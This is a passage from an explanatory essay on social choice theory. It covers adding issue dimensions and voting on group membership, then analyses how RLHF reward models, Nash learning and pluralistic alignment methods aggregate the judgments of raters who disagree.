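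Ottonelli and Porello also worry that meta-agreement is bad for pluralism. People can want different policies, but they must all describe the choice in the same way, and values that are merely different are treated as opposites. Anyone whose ranking does not fit the shared dimension may then look irrational, when they may never have accepted that dimension.

These objections weaken the explanation for the Deliberative Poll results more than the results themselves. List and colleagues measured how people ranked the options, not why. They acknowledge that rankings can become more single-peaked without meta-agreement, for example if people copy the rankings of politicians they support. Black's theorem applies either way, so the polls are evidence that discussion can make majority voting more stable, but weaker evidence that participants came to understand the issue in the same way. To test that,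 researchers would need to ask participants which considerations mattered to them and where they thought each option stood.

### Raising a new dimension

People who are losing on one dimension have a reason to introduce another. Riker thought this was one of the main ways politicians break up majorities, and he coined the word *heresthetic* for the art of setting up a choice so as to win it. His best-known example was slavery in the United States. He argued that opponents of the dominant Democratic Party used the issue to divide its northern and southern supporters. This is one of the historical cases Mackie disputes, but the tactic itself is easy to demonstrate.

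On the school board, whose members want budgets of 1, 3, 4, 8 and 10 million, the members who want 8 and 10 million cannot raise the budget above 4 million when it is the only issue. Suppose they bring up language lessons, which the schools do not yet offer. They and the member who wants 3 million would like three hours a week, while the other two want none. If an hour of lessons matters as much to everyone as a million in the budget, a proposal for 5 million and three hours passes by three votes to two. The member who wants 3 million would prefer to cut the budget but votes for the proposal because it reduces the distance between the board's policy and what that member wants from 3.16 to 2.

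If the board voted on the two questions separately, it would adopt the lessons and keep the budget at 4 million, so a germaneness rule would protect the majority against this tactic.

### Votes on who may vote

A majority can also respond to a new dimension by excluding the people who raise it. In *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026), Lageschulte and Nishimura model groups whose members vote on who may belong. Each member votes for whichever membership would lead the group to adopt the policy they prefer. The model uses the centre of the yolk to predict the group's policy. It applies to electorates and, more loosely, to whose opinions people will listen to in public debate.

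Suppose everyone's views lie on a left–right line, with the median at zero. Some scientists then raise an urgent new issue and stay neutral between left and right. Their presence moves the group's policy along this new dimension, say from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5). The policy is now further from every member on the line, so all of them would be better off without the scientists. Unless the scientists have a veto, the others can vote them out.

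The scientists are less likely to be excluded if they lean left or right. Suppose there are two of them, and the other members' ideal points are at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the line. If the scientists lean right and their presence moves policy from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), the members at 1 and 2 prefer the new policy. They do not care about the new issue, but the policy is now closer to their ideal points on the line. Together with the scientists, they can defeat a proposal to exclude the scientists by four votes to three.

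Lageschulte and Nishimura find that the scientists can move policy furthest on their issue by allying with the side whose pivotal voter, the one whose support decides the vote, is further from the centre. The scientists' arrival can also endanger others, because in some arrangements they and one side have enough votes to exclude people at the far end of the other side.

When policies lie on a single line and the group adopts the median, no majority wants to change the membership. With two or more dimensions, Lageschulte and Nishimura prove that every way of choosing policy leaves some groups unstable, provided that a group whose members all have the same ideal point adopts it. In their example, 21 of 27 members are at the corners of a triangle and six are inside it. Whatever policy the group adopts, a majority would rather let one of the six inside decide alone. Votes on membership can also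 cycle, with each electorate voting to replace itself with the next.

These results come from a model whose voters look only one step ahead and place no value on anybody's right to take part, so they exclude people more readily than most real voters would. The model's voters also never change their ideal points. Lageschulte and Nishimura note that scientists and activists might instead persuade people to care about a new issue, and that staying neutral could then be the better strategy, especially if taking sides would make the issue partisan.

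## What do AI training methods do with raters who disagree?

Developers train chatbots partly on the judgments of people who disagree about which dimensions of an answer matter. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer, and then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. One rater may look for accuracy, another for brevity and a third for caution, but the reward model gives each answer only one score.

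Developers often treat disagreement among raters as random error around a shared standard. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that instead treats the reward model as a voting rule and examines which rule it is.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the model predicts that a rater will prefer x with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible.

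Suppose 100 raters compare three answers about treating a burn. X has no safety warning, Y has one and Z has two. Sixty raters prefer shorter answers, so they rank X first, Y second and Z third. The other 40 insist on a warning but otherwise prefer shorter answers, so they rank Y first, Z second and X third. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for X, 1.55 for Y and 0 for Z.

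| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 60% | 42% |
| X or Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y or Z | 100% | 82% |

X is the Condorcet winner, but Y gets the highest score because the scores rank answers by their average share of the votes against the others, which is 60 per cent for X, 70 for Y and 20 for Z. If an answer's actual average differs from the average the scores predict, raising or lowering its score improves the fit, so the two averages are equal at the best fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the answers with higher actual averages get higher scores.

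The Borda count gives the same ranking. The central equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that in RLHF, whenever something missing from the reward model's inputs affects the raters' choices, such as who they are or which criterion they apply, the fitted scores combine those choices by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

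RLHF therefore shares the Borda count's weaknesses. Without Z, which every rater likes less than Y, X would have scored higher than Y. Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many versions of each answer the raters saw. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, though someone still has to choose how to measure similarity.

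Raters can also gain by lying. If 21 of the 60 who want X falsely say they prefer Z to Y, Y's average falls to 59.5 per cent and X gets the top score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules for AI training that remove this incentive, with random dictatorship as its main example.

Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. The scores then rank answers by how many head-to-head contests each one wins (the Copeland rule), and X comes first. But a 51 per cent majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

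The next stage of training can magnify small differences in score. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(kr), where r is the score and k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If X, Y and Z start out equally likely, raising k from 1 to 5 increases Y's probability from 51 to 82 per cent and reduces X's from 38 to 18 per cent.

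### Overruling everyone

So far, each answer has had its own score. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from an answer's features. Changing how the model uses one feature therefore changes many scores at once.

Suppose the reward model can only multiply the number of warnings by some weight, and 80 of the 100 raters, rather than 40, insist on a warning. The weight must be positive to rank Y and Z above X, as those 80 want. The best fit does have a positive weight, but this also ranks Z above Y, although all 100 raters prefer Y.

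This example uses a very crude reward model, which cannot express what the 80 raters want. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the problem can arise even when the model could represent each rater's ranking perfectly. They studied *linear* reward models, which add up an answer's features with a weight on each, and two conditions:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
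- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a ranking that the reward model can represent, the scores follow that ranking.

Bradley–Terry training can violate both conditions, as can any method in a broad family that penalizes scores that conflict with raters' preferences. Training on majority labels can guarantee the second condition but not the first. Ge and colleagues proved that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's preference between each pair of answers.

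Their alternative rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, meets both conditions. It fills the ranking one place at a time, trying answers in order of how many other answers they beat by majority vote. It accepts an answer only if some linear reward function could produce the resulting ranking without contradicting a unanimous preference.

Later work tested whether less drastic changes would be enough. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) showed that both failures persist even with a more flexible reward model, whose scores can be polynomials of limited degree. Choosing the comparisons so that they evenly cover all directions in the feature space restores Pareto optimality but not majority consistency.

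*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the features and comparisons as given. It lets each answer's score depart from the linear formula and calculates the smallest total departure that satisfies the conditions. Developers can score new answers only with the formula, so a second version also penalizes the formula's own mistakes. On a real dataset that recorded individual raters' choices, this version's formula broke the conditions 16 per cent less often than linear Bradley–Terry training did, which is still far from guaranteeing that the conditions hold.

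### Cycles in rating data

Even a reward model that can give each answer any score cannot reproduce a majority cycle. To match the majority votes of Mara, Nils and Omar on the first three hygiene plans, for example, the scores would have to put P above Q, Q above R and R above P, which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three plans the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, as it would if the raters were indifferent.

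Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some set of scores matches every majority preference unless those preferences form a cycle. But standard training may not find those scores, as the answers about burns show.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. They assume at least three raters, each of whom independently draws a complete ranking at random. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely, while a more general version allows some rankings to be likelier than others, within limits. With n answers, the chance that there is a Condorcet winner falls towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three raters, and almost as fast as 1/n for many raters.

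Part of the reason is that a long list offers many opportunities for a cycle. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three. If three raters rank them at random, each set has a one in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so we should expect six or seven cycles. But real raters share many opinions about what makes an answer good, which makes cycles less likely.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professional designers rank images as random raters would. Two groups of five designers ranked the output of four image-generating models on nine criteria in all, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The study measured how far the designers' rankings agreed, how large the majorities were and how often majority preferences formed cycles. On every criterion, at least two of these three measures ruled out random ranking. The theorem's simplest assumption,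 that raters rank at random, therefore does not describe these designers, though they agreed only moderately.

Other studies have counted cycles of different kinds:

- *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) examined seven datasets on food, jokes, films, an election and video games. Most contained cycles, and in five of them more than half of the items or players belonged to one.
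- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges of long answers. The rate of cycles was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. These are inconsistencies within a single judge, not within a majority.
- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of performance, such as accuracy and speed, as voters choosing between AI models. It found a cycle in 51 of 57 academic subjects, but it searched every set of three measures and needed only one cycle per subject.

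These figures don't measure how often majorities of human raters form cycles over chatbot answers. Measuring that requires several people to judge the same pairs, but many training datasets have only one judgment per pair. In those datasets, an apparent cycle might come from three people who would have agreed on a ranking if each had judged every pair without mistakes.

In practice, developers can accept some error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large project that used a Bradley–Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that partly cycle. It attributes the cycles to near ties, matters of taste and conflicts between groups of raters. The resulting errors do little harm when options are nearly tied, but may matter a great deal to one group when groups conflict.

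### Nash learning

In *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Google DeepMind introduced, the developer trains a model to predict what share of raters would prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a score. Two copies of a chatbot then compete to give the answer that more raters would prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, a way of answering that no other would beat more than half the time on average.

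For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. If the three hygiene plans were answers to a prompt, the chatbot would give each one a third of the time. A real chatbot only approximates this, because the predicted shares contain errors, training may stop before reaching the equilibrium, and developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes another method that works directly from comparisons.

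Liu and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, Nash learning mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner. On the question about burns, it would always give X, which 40 of the 100 raters like least. Some researchers hope that Nash learning will protect minority views by producing more varied answers, but without the penalty it does so only when majorities conflict with one another and no answer wins every vote.

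Exact copies of an answer do not distort a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can, however similar they are.

### How much satisfaction is lost?

Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of users each lose one unit of satisfaction from seeing this information and 20 per cent each gain ten. Including it would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 units, but a chatbot trained on users' comparisons would learn to leave it out because the majority prefer answers without it.

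Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large such losses can be. They assume that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A user who values x at u(x) and y at u(y) prefers x with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). A higher β means that users more reliably choose the answer they value more. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method achieves.

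Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, and about 20 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because its supporters nearly always choose it while the other users only slightly prefer the alternatives. The other answers also tie with one another. The special answer gives an average satisfaction of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other, but the vote shares don't show which answer it is.

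If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). Nash learning achieves this bound. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that bound when there is no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

| β | Chance of preferring an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
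|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

More reliable choices lead to larger losses because they reveal less about how strongly users prefer an answer. When β is low, users with a weak preference choose almost at random while those with a strong preference do not, so vote shares reflect the strength of their preferences. When β is high, both groups nearly always choose the answer they prefer.

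Adding the penalty can make RLHF much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β. Suppose raters mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the original chatbot rarely gives. Nearly everyone loves c, slightly likes a and sees no value in b, but a tiny minority values only b. If the minority is just large enough, b wins against c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. The penalty keeps c rare, so training pushes the chatbot towards b, even though nearly everyone prefers a.

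In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the original chatbot gives. They studied a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be, and found that its distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning, when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. Developers can therefore avoid much of the danger by asking raters to compare answers from the original chatbot.

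A training method can satisfy users well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses the information a chatbot has about its users to give different groups different mixtures of answers. A user can belong to several groups but receives only one mixture. The method extends Nash learning's guarantee to every group at once. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The developer must choose the groups in advance, and the method helps most when members of a group like the same answers.

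Asking raters for more information would also help. With only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

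### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest way to preserve a disagreement about criteria is to score each criterion separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each set of comparisons separately and on both together, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

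| Reward model | Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A developer who knows which criterion each rater used can train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then choose how much weight to give each. If the developer instead trains one model on both kinds of comparison, the trade-off depends partly on how many of each the dataset contains. To set the weights, somebody still has to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given risk of harm.

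The last row of the table shows an approach for when nobody recorded the criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a spread of possible scores for each answer, wide where raters' choices conflict and narrow where they agree. Ranking answers by the average of each spread put the harmful answer first 32.1 per cent of the time. Ranking them by a score near the bottom of the spread reduced this to 13.4 per cent without making the model any worse at judging helpfulness. This comes close to judging each answer by the criterion it satisfies least, which suits a conflict between helpfulness and harm but could also suppress answers that are merely unpopular with a few people.

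Other methods estimate each rater's preferences separately. Suppose answers are points in a space whose dimensions include length and caution, and each rater prefers answers closer to their ideal point. Each comparison then shows which side of the halfway line between two answers the rater's ideal point is on, just as each vote on the hygiene panel separated supporters from opponents. Several comparisons narrow the ideal point's location to a small region. If raters instead differ in how much weight they give each dimension, each comparison rules out some of the possible weights. Halpern and colleagues explain that most people provide too few comparisons to train a separate model for each. These methods therefore learn the dimensions from everybody's choices and estimate only a few numbers for each person.

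A developer can also train a small set of reward models that together reproduce the raters' disagreements, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes. For the answers about burns, one reward model would rank X first and have 60 per cent of the weight, and another would rank Y first and have 40 per cent. The chatbot could then show both answers, let the user choose between them, or pick one at random in those proportions.

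Such personalization is like letting each district set its own hygiene policy, and has a similar limit. A warning that annoys one user may protect someone else, and a chatbot that always matches its user's views may narrow what that user learns. Some answers must also be the same for everyone, so the developer still needs a way to combine preferences.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules directly to a system's whole way of behaving, which AI researchers call its policy. It measures the volume of the set of policies that a person ranks below a given one, instead of counting them, much as Feld and Grofman used areas for the Borda count. This also allows rules that let a group of people veto a share of the policies in proportion to the group's size. Unlike an average score, such a veto protects a minority from the outcomes it likes least.

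### Why do raters disagree?

Which of these methods is appropriate depends on why the raters disagree. If they agree on what matters but make mistakes, averaging their choices cancels out errors. If they weight the dimensions differently, averaging produces a compromise that nobody chose. Asking each rater the same question more than once can help tell the two cases apart, since a rater who changes their answer is not expressing a stable difference from other people.

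*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for such changes in PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries. It found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt. These cases show that some raters are inconsistent, but they don't show how common this is, because the search selected only pairs with a gap of at least 15 points.

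The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study seem to have differed more systematically. Besides ranking the images, they marked whether each contained no, minor or major elements that did not belong. The share of images marked as major ranged from 3 per cent for one designer to 26 per cent for another, which suggests that they used different thresholds. On more than half of the images, the designers disagreed only about whether a problem was minor or absent.

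Agreement also depended on the criterion. Judgments of typography and spatial accuracy contained about twice as much shared signal as those of colour harmony. Scoring each criterion separately would let a developer rely more on the criteria where people agree. But each criterion had its own set of prompts, so the data cannot show how an individual designer would weigh better typography against worse colours.

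Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from unrecorded influences on the raters. In one version of their model, this share was 89 per cent for helpfulness comparisons and 77 per cent for harmlessness comparisons, but 53 per cent for the two combined. Much of what looked like noise in the combined data therefore came from asking raters two different questions. When all raters answer the same question, this measure cannot separate error from differences in raters' weights, because both would lower it.

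### Are preferences the wrong input?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to building AI systems around preferences at all. A choice between two answers does not show the rater's reasons, and people may hold values they cannot reduce to a common scale. Some preferences, such as a wish to harm others, also deserve no weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its role, as we expect of a doctor or a teacher, and that everyone the system affects should help negotiate those standards.

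Like the stewards at the horse race, raters might then judge which answer about burns meets the standard for medical advice instead of choosing the one they prefer. The 60 raters who prefer an answer with no warning might agree that it needs one.

One reply is that people will also disagree about the standards. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI system is the result of combining preferences about principles, and that somebody must still decide what to do when the principles conflict. Negotiation may settle more than a vote would, because people can exchange reasons and sometimes accept the same standard on different grounds. But if they fail to agree, they need a rule for choosing among standards, and majority voting over standards can also produce cycles.

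A second reply is that people often recognize a good answer more easily than they can explain what makes it good. Comparisons can capture this knowledge even if they are a poor way to settle how a chatbot should behave. A developer could use them to test whether a standard leads to acceptable answers, and revise the standard or the training data when the two conflict.

Developers can also collect raters' reasons along with their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which learns principles from both, compared the explanations raters gave for particular choices with what people said in a survey about how AI should behave. Fairness came up in 0.7 per cent of the explanations and 11.5 per cent of the survey responses, and tone in 3.6 per cent and 25.5 per cent. The gap in fairness may be partly because few ordinary prompts raise the issue. But a developer who learned only from the explanations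 would find little sign that people care about fairness, and the survey alone would not show which answers people consider fair.
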